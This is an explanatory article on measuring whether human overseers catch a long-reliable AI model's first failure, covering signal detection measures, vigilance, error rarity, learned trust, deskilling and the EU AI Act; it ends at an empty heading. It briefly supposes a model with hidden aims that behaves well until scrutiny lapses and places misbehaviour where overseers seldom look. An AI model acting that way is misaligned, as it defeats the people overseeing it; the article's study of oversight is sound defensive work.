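# Testing whether overseers notice when a long-reliable AI model starts to fail

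## What the test is for and the terms it uses

Organisations that use AI models often assign a person, the overseer, to check the models' outputs and reject or correct them when necessary. At a software company, for example, an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) might write changes to the code, which a human reviewer must approve before they take effect. For six weeks every change is correct, and the reviewer approves them all, sometimes after asking a question. Then the agent writes a change that wrongly removes a check on who may read customers' records. The code still runs, and the agent's summary reads like all the earlier ones. The reviewer may notice the error or may approve this change too.

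A test of oversight after long reliability measures how likely an overseer is to notice when a long-reliable model starts to fail. Testers let an overseer work through a long run of correct output, called the reliable stretch. They then make the output turn wrong in a controlled way and record whether the overseer flags it and how soon. The onset is the moment the output turns wrong, and the first failure is the first error the overseer meets after the stretch. Testers want to estimate p(n), the probability that an overseer flags the first failure after n correct outputs. Each overseer can meet a first failure only once, because someone who has just caught the model in an error will not go back to trusting it as before. Testers therefore have to use a group of overseers and estimate p(n) as the share who flag the first failure.

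Earlier work gives reasons to expect p(n) to fall as n grows. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared a person is to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they write that "oversight degrades the overseer". In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that an agent that is right most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and failures become harder to spot. These arguments concern the direction of the curve. Only measurement can settle how steep it is for a given job and whether it levels off at 80% or at 20%.

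Developers already rely on assumptions about whether overseers would notice a long-reliable model starting to fail. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and Google DeepMind wrote one to show that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while evading detection. In part of the argument, it assumes that AI systems working inside the company receive oversight at least as strong as human employees do. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers object that this baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated", and add that people scrutinise AI less as they come to trust it more. The objection seems right, but the point about declining scrutiny is also a claim about p(n) and needs the same kind of evidence.

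### Why a short test cannot supply the number

A brief test with many errors is quicker to run, but it may overstate how often reviewers would catch the first error after a long run of correct work. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer checks 100 of the agent's changes in one afternoon, 20 of them wrong, and catches 17 of the 20, or 85%. Suppose also that among reviewers who have seen 2,000 correct changes in a row (about 67 a working day for six weeks), only half catch the first wrong one.

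With one output in five wrong, an overseer sees on average four correct outputs between errors. The afternoon's test therefore estimates p(n) only for n around four, and only roughly, because after the first error the overseer already knows that the agent makes mistakes. Testing ten thousand outputs at the same error rate would narrow the 85% estimate to within two percentage points, but it would not help estimate p(2,000). A company that assumed its reviewers would catch 85% of first failures in the seventh week would expect 15 of every 100 to get through, when the true number is 50.

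Short tests can answer other questions, such as whether an overseer's confidence is a reliable guide to how well they detect defects. In the main study of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked through programming tasks with the help of an agent. Its work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning one that nothing flagged. Participants were often very confident when they missed the silent defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misread evidence of it. This is a good reason to measure detection rates rather than rely on overseers' confidence. But participants encountered the defects and visible failures within a single experiment, without first seeing a long record of correct work, so the study doesn't show how well people detect failures after such a record.

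Records of ordinary work fall short for a different reason. If a reviewer approves every change for six weeks, they may be carefully reviewing a flawless agent's work, or they may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, and for a falling rate of disagreement with the agent. Both are fair warning signs, but reviewers also speed up as they get to know the code, and disagree less when the agent improves.

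Testers can avoid this problem by planting errors themselves, because they then know the right response to each one. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and regard a missed one as "direct evidence of degraded judgement", which is too strong for a single miss. The fresh reviewer in the invented example catches 85% of errors and so misses 15%. A reviewer whose catch rate has fallen to 50% is only about 3.3 times as likely to miss a given error. Showing that judgement has degraded requires the reviewer's early catch rate as well as the late one.

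### What is under test, and what is not

The test result reflects both the overseer and the working arrangement. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They say oversight can work when a person takes over after the system fails, when a person detects its errors, or when the person and the system together do better than either alone. A test with a reliable stretch concerns error detection. Gaube and colleagues argue that to detect errors, overseers must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly.

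A miss can come from a lapse at any of those points, and several of them are outside the overseer's control. For example, the screen may show the agent's summary but hide the changed lines, or a daily quota may leave three minutes per change. If testers report a detection rate without the time per item, the display, the quota and the training, readers can't tell what conditions the rate applies to. Blaming the overseer for a miss can also be unfair. Passi and Singh warn that overseers without real means to supervise an agent become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. A low score can reflect the quota, and an employer who attributes it to the reviewer may replace the reviewer and leave the quota unchanged.

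The test measures how often an overseer misses errors. The harm to expect from an AI system depends on that rate, on how often the system goes wrong, and on how much damage a missed error does. Because testers produce the failures themselves, the test doesn't show how often the model would have failed unprompted. A low p(2,000) is therefore no evidence that a failure is coming.

Testers do not need a theory of why a model might start to fail. The cause could be a faulty update or drift, a growing mismatch between the model and the data it now receives. It could also be intent, if the model had aims of its own and had behaved well until people stopped looking closely. The overseer sees only the output, so the cause matters only through its effect on how the errors look. A bad update might cause many crude errors at once, while drift would more likely start with small errors in unusual cases.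 Intent is harder to test for because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, an agent that can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect can keep its misbehaviour there. Testers who plant crude errors learn how well people catch crude errors, and should be cautious about applying that result to a model that misbehaves where it expects no inspection.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

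A detection rate can mislead when it stands alone, because an overseer who flags everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory deals with this. It covers any task in which someone must tell two kinds of item apart on uncertain evidence, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. For the code reviewer the two kinds of item are wrong changes and correct ones, and to flag a change is to query or reject it. The invented afternoon with 100 outputs might come out like this:

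| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 17 (hits) | 3 (misses) | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 8 (false alarms) | 72 (correct approvals) | 80 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, which in this example is 17/20, or 0.85. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags, here 8/80, or 0.10. F is easily confused with the share of flags that are mistaken, which is 8/25, or 0.32. That share changes with the proportion of outputs that are wrong, even if H and F stay the same.

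The theory assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the amounts overlap because some wrong outputs look innocent and some correct ones look odd. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and it is higher when the amounts overlap less. The criterion is the level of suspicion above which the overseer flags an output. An overseer who lowers the criterion catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Catching more errors with fewer false alarms requires greater sensitivity.

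Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that separate the two. Sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and the criterion is c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area is to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0; z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Excel's NORMSINV function calculates z. For the table, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.32 and c is 0.12. An overseer with a d′ of zero could not tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. A positive c means the overseer leans towards approval, and a c of zero means no leaning either way.

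Only half of the reviewers who have seen 2,000 correct changes catch the first failure, so their hit rate, H, is 0.50, and z(0.50) is 0. Interpreting this result also requires their false-alarm rate, F, which testers can measure over the last days of the reliable stretch. They can't measure H there, because the stretch contains no failures to catch. If these reviewers still query 10% of correct changes, their d′ has dropped from 2.32 to 1.28, which means they have become worse at telling good code from bad. If they now query only 1%, their d′ is 2.33, almost unchanged, but c has risen from 0.12 to 1.16. In that case they can still tell good code from bad about as well as before, but they need much more evidence before they query a change.

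In the first case, c also rises, to 0.64, although the reviewers query correct changes exactly as often as before. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, and the midpoint shifts when the curves move closer together.

Whatever causes a decline in detection, the right remedy depends on whether sensitivity or criterion has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of quality-control inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and the remedies based on that finding would fail if the cause were a loss of sensitivity. The formulas separate sensitivity from criterion only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of output, with the same spread for each. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful, and it cannot be checked with flag-or-approve data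 alone. A correction for unequal spread exists, but it requires overseers to rate how sure they are.

### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Such a test looks for what the EU's AI Act calls automation bias. Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that writes ordinary business software would probably fall outside it. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its overseers monitor it for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article sets no detection rate and prescribes no test, but it requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use".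 On a plain reading, that period includes the seventh week as well as the first day.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems that count as high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The legislators said they postponed the duty partly because the technical standards meant to define compliance were late.

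It is not yet clear how those standards will treat oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect something between two extremes. One is a checklist, on which an auditor checks, for example, whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to overtrust AI. The other is a study in which researchers have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they detect its wrong outputs. The checklist is cheap but may certify oversight that does not work. The study requires money and expertise, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often it should be repeated. The code reviewer in the seventh week could satisfy the checklist item and still approve the bad change. A study could also fail to reveal the problem if it lasts one afternoon and one output in five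 is wrong.

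## Four ways in which an overseer's attention declines

People who watch continuously for occasional signals start to miss more of them after about half an hour, so a study can detect this form of decline in one afternoon. Other forms, some of them slower, may occur because errors have become rare, because overseers have come to trust the model, or because they no longer practise the skills that checking requires. A study design that reveals one of these declines may hide another. For example, frequent breaks would largely remove the effect of long watching but would not help a reviewer who has forgotten how to read the code.

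The reviewer in the seventh week could be affected by all four kinds of decline at once. A low hit rate would not show which of them caused the misses, so the designer has to decide in advance what to vary and what to hold constant.

### Time on task

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer step round a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. They detected fewer double steps as the watch went on, and the decline was robust after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, they started at around 70% and ended slightly above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.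 Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention made no difference.

People also respond more slowly as a watch continues. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, participants watched for double steps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they missed more double steps and took longer to press the button. Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

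Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what changes in the watcher. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion rises, but detections did not fall in their experiments, which weakens their case. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded instead that sensitivity falls. Using a clock whose hand moved steadily but sometimes paused briefly, they found that d′ fell even when participants could not choose their criterion. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett proposed that people stop looking part of the time.

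Jerison and Pickett's explanation matters for overseers because unread outputs can look like a change in judgement. Suppose the reviewer from the invented afternoon, who flags 85% of wrong changes and 10% of correct ones, starts approving half of the changes unread and reads the rest as carefully as before. Both rates halve, to 42.5% and 5%. As a result, d′ falls from 2.32 to 1.46 and c rises from 0.12 to 0.92. The reviewer appears to have become less able to spot errors and more reluctant to flag them, even though they judge the changes they do read just as they did before.

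Some of the conflicting results depended on the event rate, which is the number of items, wrong and correct, that a person has to judge per minute. At slow rates the criterion rose and sensitivity usually held steady, while at fast rates sensitivity could also fall. Raja Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute over three 15-minute blocks. Some listeners had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained all the evidence they needed. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms fell in all the groups, but sensitivity (d′) fell only among listeners who had to compare from memory at the fast rate.

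Later work found losses of sensitivity more widely. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies and found some loss in most of the 138 conditions. The size of the loss depended on event rate for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues argued that many of these losses were artefacts. Participants in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms, so when the criterion rises there is almost no room for the false alarm rate to fall. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer at first flags 84% of wrong changes and 1% of correct ones, then becomes more cautious about flagging, so that the rates drop to 59% and 0.1%. The true d′ is 3.32 both times. But if testers show the reviewer only 50 correct changes each time, they will probably see no false alarms either time. They would then record a large fall in hits with no change in false alarms, and might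 wrongly conclude that the reviewer has become worse at telling good code from bad.

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to report words for four-legged creatures. For one group they mixed in the names of other creatures as lures, which drew more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity did not fall.

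Klein and Feltmate accept that very low false alarm rates and periods of inattention can each make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. But they don't think this justifies rejecting sensitivity loss in all vigilance tasks, and they want researchers to repeat the older comparisons with methods that avoid the artefact. Their view seems right, because the evidence is mixed. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani varied the strength of the signals and found evidence of a sensitivity loss, a rising criterion and lapses together. When another group applied the same method to a larger set of data, they found evidence of lapses instead of a sensitivity loss.

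Theories of why these declines happen also vary. Jane Mackworth thought that the brain responds less and less to a repeated event. Other theorists propose that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, or that people drift into thinking about something else. A. Craig proposed that people begin a watch expecting too many signals, then report fewer until their reports match the true number. Klein and Feltmate expect several of these processes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task. On Craig's account, an overseer would end up flagging almost nothing during a reliable stretch, when the true number of errors is zero.

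It is unclear how much of the vigilance literature applies to code reviewers. A reviewer who gets 67 changes in an eight-hour day sees one about every seven minutes, whereas See and colleagues' comparison of event rates covered roughly 5 to 60 a minute. The code also stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it, while a double step lasts only a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals persist. Time on task may therefore matter less for code review than for an overseer who watches an agent's actions scroll past in real time.

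Testers can isolate the effect of time on task by having some overseers meet the first failure twenty minutes into a session and others two hours in, after the same number of correct outputs. If the late group misses the failure more often, testers can give a third group a half-hour break just before a late failure. If this group does better than the late group, that suggests time on task caused the extra misses, since a short break is unlikely to undo six weeks of learned trust.

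### Rarity of errors

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed it by asking volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a comparison between a set of about 2,000 images, 2% of which contained a target, and a set of a few hundred, half of which did. The volunteers missed targets significantly more often at the lower rate and raised fewer false alarms. When targets were very common, people raised more false alarms and missed fewer targets.

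For most purposes, a higher criterion is a sensible response when errors are rare. If only one change in a thousand is wrong, a slightly odd-looking change is far more likely to be correct than wrong. But a missed error may do much more harm than an unnecessary query, so an overseer who makes few mistakes overall may still be making the more harmful kind.

The best evidence from professionals at work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a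 single laboratory session of about three hours, where the share with cancer was 50%.

| | In the clinic (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs of disease were visible.

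By a rough calculation from the figures, c rises from −0.28 to 0.16 between laboratory and clinic, and d′ falls from 1.79 to 1.37. If each reading counts as independent, the rise in c is about three times its standard error, but the fall in d′ is less than one and a half times its standard error. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the radiologists became more reluctant to flag, but weak evidence that they became worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

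The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and their decisions had no consequences for patients. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, so it is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. But a radiologist in a busy clinic may face interruptions and time pressure absent from a laboratory. The experiment could not remove this difference, because radiologists would have noticed at once that something was wrong if a real screening list had been filled with cancers.

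Professional airport officers show the same tendency. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes a study in which Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained officers sets of baggage images. Prohibited items were scarce in the first three sets, common in the fourth and scarce again in the last. The officers detected a larger share of the items in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the last. All the officers saw the sets in the same order, so practice may have contributed. Still, the carry-over suggests that a recent run of targets can lower an officer's criterion for a while. A tester who inserts many errors into a short session could do the same to an overseer.

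Experience does not seem to stop people from missing rare problems. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) report that security professionals, like novices in earlier research, failed to detect fake identity documents when these were rare.

Part of the effect may arise because searchers look at fewer things. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, searchers decide faster that nothing is there and look directly at fewer objects in each image. Similarly, a code reviewer would approve changes faster and open fewer files. Response times therefore get shorter, unlike in a long watch, where people become slower.

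Overseers may also miss a rare kind of error even when other errors are common. A reviewer who finds clumsy variable names every day may never encounter a missing permission check. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzes millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport scanning and reports that players were very poor at detecting items that almost never appeared. If testers fill the reliable stretch with harmless faults, overseers may keep flagging those faults but still be unprepared for the failure that testers care about.

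To isolate the effect of the error rate, testers should compare overseers who judge the same items at different error rates, with the same session length and instructions. This takes a lot of material, because at an error rate of 2%, an overseer has to judge about 2,000 outputs to see 40 wrong ones. Testers should also give all groups the same feedback. An overseer who never learns about missed errors will think errors are rarer than they are, and each miss reinforces that impression.

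### Learned trust

Trust is directed at a particular source, whereas rarity concerns how often errors occur from any source. For example, a reviewer may read a new colleague's code line by line but only glance at the agent's, because the agent has a good record.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such trust can make people worse at noticing failures. Forty participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to detect the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed high or low throughout. For others, it switched between the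 same two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. Both groups had spent the same time on the task, so fatigue cannot easily explain the difference. The rarity of failures is also a poor explanation, because the constant condition included a low reliability level at which the routine failed often. More likely, people who saw steady performance, even when it was mediocre, had no reason to renew their checks, while the other group kept seeing that the routine could get worse.

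In a second experiment, monitoring was the participants' only task. They detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency here seems to have depended on having other tasks, which led people to give less attention to a system that appeared to need little. That may be reasonable until the system fails. A test in which reviewers only review could therefore find no decline, even if the same people would miss the failure on an ordinary day, when they also have meetings, messages and their own programming.

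Unlike people in a first-failure test, participants in this experiment met failures repeatedly over two hours, so they knew the routine could fail. Experiments with a single failure after a long faultless run come closer to the reviewer's position. It is also hard to extrapolate from 20 minutes in a simulator to six weeks at a desk, because trust may deepen over that time or level off early, and the 1993 results don't show which.

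Complacency is easy to confuse with automation bias, and the AI Act defines automation bias broadly enough to cover both. In the narrower sense, complacency is a failure to check. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's answer over one's own judgement, and it can affect someone who has looked at all the evidence. Suppose the agent removes the permission check and writes in its summary that the check now happens elsewhere. A complacent reviewer approves the change without opening the file. A reviewer with automation bias opens the file and sees that the check is gone, but believes the summary without looking for the new location.

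A hit rate doesn't distinguish a reviewer who never looked at an error from one who looked and still missed it, but records of what each reviewer opened can help. If a reviewer never displayed the relevant lines, they missed the error before they could judge the code. If the lines were on the screen for several minutes, the reviewer probably read them and either misunderstood them or deferred to the agent. To find out which, testers can show similar reviewers the same change without the agent's summary. If those reviewers catch the error much more often, the summary persuaded the original reviewers to accept the change.

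Complacency should reduce false alarms along with hits, since a reviewer who does not open a correct change has little reason to query it. Average checking time should fall too, though perhaps unevenly, because a reviewer might skip routine changes and still study the large ones. Automation bias should also reduce hits and false alarms, but it should affect checking time less.

To isolate the effect of trust, testers should hold the error rate and session length constant and vary the source's history, as Parasuraman and colleagues did. For a code agent, testers could instead vary the name on the output after the reliable stretch, showing half of the reviewers the faulty change under the familiar agent's name and half under the name of an agent they have never worked with. If reviewers caught the fault more often under the unfamiliar name, that would show that trust in the familiar agent had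 made them less likely to catch it. This comparison works only if reviewers notice the name and do not extend their trust to every agent.

### Loss of skill

An overseer may also check carefully and still miss an error because their ability to recognise it has faded. A reviewer who once wrote access-control code every week may have written none since the agent arrived. Bainbridge's irony of automation covers both this loss of skill and inattention.

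The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided procedures from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI's arrival, while doctors were getting used to it.

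Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided procedures (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI's introduction.

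These percentages are not hit rates, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed. If 40% of patients had an adenoma, a detection rate of 28.4% would mean a hit rate of 71%, and 22.4% would mean 56%. But if the true share of patients with adenomas had fallen from 40% to about 32%, the recorded rates would have been the same with no loss of skill. The study has no false alarm rate either, so it can't be used to calculate d′. It also found little change in advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which averaged 0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after.

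Workload is another possible explanation. The analysis covers 795 procedures before the AI arrived and 1,382 after, of which 648 were unaided and 734 used the AI. That is a rise of 74%, from about 42 procedures per doctor to about 73. The true rise was probably larger, because the later count leaves out each centre's first 100 procedures with the AI in place. Doctors with more patients may have found fewer adenomas because they hurried or grew tired. The statistical adjustment considered the doctors' experience and the patients' characteristics, but not the number of procedures per day.

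The counts are an imperfect measure of how busy the doctors were, since they include only diagnostic examinations that met the study's conditions. The objection therefore shows that the comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes at the same centres, but not that workload caused the drop. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds general trends over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation to the possible explanations. Following similar centres without AI through the same months would have helped to account for most of these.

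A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

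| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a growth after AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The estimate in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss as large as Poland's, but a smaller loss is still possible.

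The two findings may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues did not count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish loss may have been mainly in small adenomas, since detection of advanced ones held steady. The Norwegian doctors also had a long unaided phase in which they could regain any skill they had lost, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it. On a day without it, a doctor used to on-screen markers might search less actively without having lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues measured a change in unaided performance, and the "deskilling" in their title is only one possible cause of it.

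These studies also didn't test oversight. The doctors were finding growths themselves, with or without AI help, and nobody asked them to catch the AI's mistakes. If using AI does erode the skill of finding growths, it plausibly also erodes the skill of noticing when the AI has missed one. The same inference applies to code review only if judging code depends on regularly writing it, which someone would have to test.

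A real loss of skill should lower sensitivity. Hits should fall and false alarms should stay level or rise, because an overseer who understands the code less well will also query more changes that are fine. Response times could rise or fall, since some people slow down when a task gets harder and others no longer notice what needs thought.

To isolate loss of skill, testers need to remove the other reasons overseers miss errors. They can give overseers a short set of unfamiliar changes, tell them that many are wrong, and ask them to work without the agent's help. The overseers should also take an equally difficult set before the reliable stretch begins, and a comparison group who spend those weeks doing the work by hand should take both sets. If only the overseers' d′ falls, loss of skill is the most likely cause. Six weeks may be too short for overseers to lose any skill.

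### Telling the four apart

The table sets out the pattern to expect from each decline. Entries with "probably" are inferences from the mechanism and not measured results.

| | Time on task | Rarity of errors | Learned trust | Loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to develop | About half an hour; a break can reverse it | Within a session, once people learn that errors are rare | About 20 minutes in a simulator; probably longer at work | Probably months |
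| Hits | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| False alarms | Usually fall | Usually fall | Probably fall | Probably level or higher |
| Response times | Longer | Shorter when the person finds nothing | Probably shorter | Uncertain |
| Main change | Higher criterion, lapses, sometimes lower sensitivity | Higher criterion, less searching | Less checking | Lower sensitivity |
| Isolating comparison | Early or late in a session, with or without a break | Same items at different error rates | Same items and error rate, different history or source | Forewarned and unaided, before and after, with a comparison group |

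Rarity and trust are the hardest pair to separate, because a reliable stretch creates both. After six weeks without an error, an overseer has reason to expect few errors and to trust the model, and these may be largely the same belief. Both should lead to quicker approvals, fewer queries and more misses. Testers can partly separate them by having overseers also check a second source that often makes mistakes, so that errors are common in the day's work but still absent from the reliable model's output. If overseers keep catching the second source's errors but miss the reliable model's first failure, a general expectation that errors are rare cannot explain the miss. An expectation that this one model rarely makes errors still could, and it is doubtful whether any experiment could distinguish that expectation from trust.

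A fall in d′ is not enough to diagnose a loss of skill. Skipping outputs lowers d′ even when judgement is intact, as with the reviewer who read only half of the changes, and fatigue may lower it too. Response times can help distinguish skipping from a loss of skill if testers look at the whole distribution and not only the average. A reviewer who skips half the changes will have a cluster of approvals that took a few seconds, which a loss of skill probably would not produce.

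Testers can learn very little from the first failure alone about why an overseer's attention declined. Each overseer either flags it or doesn't, and one who misses it may have been tired, complacent or out of practice. Testers can learn more if, after recording the result, they tell the overseers that the agent has started to fail, let them rest, and give them the set of unfamiliar changes with many errors. Overseers who do as well on it as they did six weeks earlier still have the skill. But because the warning, the rest and the frequent errors come together, testers can't tell from a good score which of the other three declines caused the miss.

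## Setting the reliable stretch and the failure that ends it

To test oversight after a long reliable stretch, a designer has to decide how long the model works correctly, how few errors it makes in that time, when it fails and what the failure looks like. These choices determine what the hit rate measures. For example, one reviewer might miss a removed permission check after six faultless weeks, while another might take three days to notice that an agent's work has become slightly worse. The designer can't use one result to predict the other.

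### Experiments with a single failure

In 1970 the psychologists Michel Loeb and John Binford reduced a listening task to one signal per session. Participants had no chance to learn how often to expect a signal, which they soon learn in most vigilance experiments because those present many signals.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, applied the same idea to automation. They divided 36 students into three groups. One group steered, managed the fuel and monitored the engines at the same time in a flight simulation. Another only monitored the engines, and the third did a simple visual watch. Each 30-minute session contained a single failure, in either the first or the last ten minutes.

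In the group with all three tasks, the detection rate for the automation's failure was 58%, compared with 83% when these students handled engine malfunctions under manual control during practice. In the simple watch, the detection rate was 42%. Both groups detected the failure more often when it came early. The students who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late, which fits the finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that people detect failures efficiently when monitoring is their only job. But detection was poor in the simple watch, which was also a single task, so perhaps a single task protects attention only if it keeps a person occupied.

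The experiment is better evidence that people often miss single failures than of the exact rate, because the groups were small. The 36 students were split into three groups of about 12, and if 58% of 12 people detect a failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 81%. The 83% is also uncertain because the article's count of misses during practice doesn't match its percentages.

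An earlier experiment shows why testers should not treat a second failure as equivalent to the first. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. The students had to notice when two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude, which required constantly comparing numbers. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these cases but missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. The other half watched the same traffic without the aid.

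| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Early case: students who detected it | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Early case: average time to detect | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Late case: students who detected it | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Late case: average time to detect | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Students with the aid took twice as long as those without it to notice the first case it missed, although by then it had announced only about four cases. It announced roughly 17 more before its second miss, when the gap between the groups shrank to two seconds, although the researchers had expected the students to depend on the aid even more by then. Over the two hours, the students without the aid slowed by almost ten seconds, while those with it did not slow.

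The most likely reason the gap closed is that all 20 students with the aid had already caught it in a mistake. They knew it could stay silent, so they may have searched more for themselves. Thackray and Touchstone suggest that the students stayed alert because their instructions described them as a backup for the aid. But the students had the same instructions at the first miss, when they were slow, so the instructions alone can't explain the change. The gap may also have closed by chance. By a rough calculation that treats each student's two times as unrelated, the change in the gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error. Even so, a tester who averaged the two misses would have reported a delay of 8 seconds, when the delay at the first failure was 14 seconds.

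### How long the stretch should be

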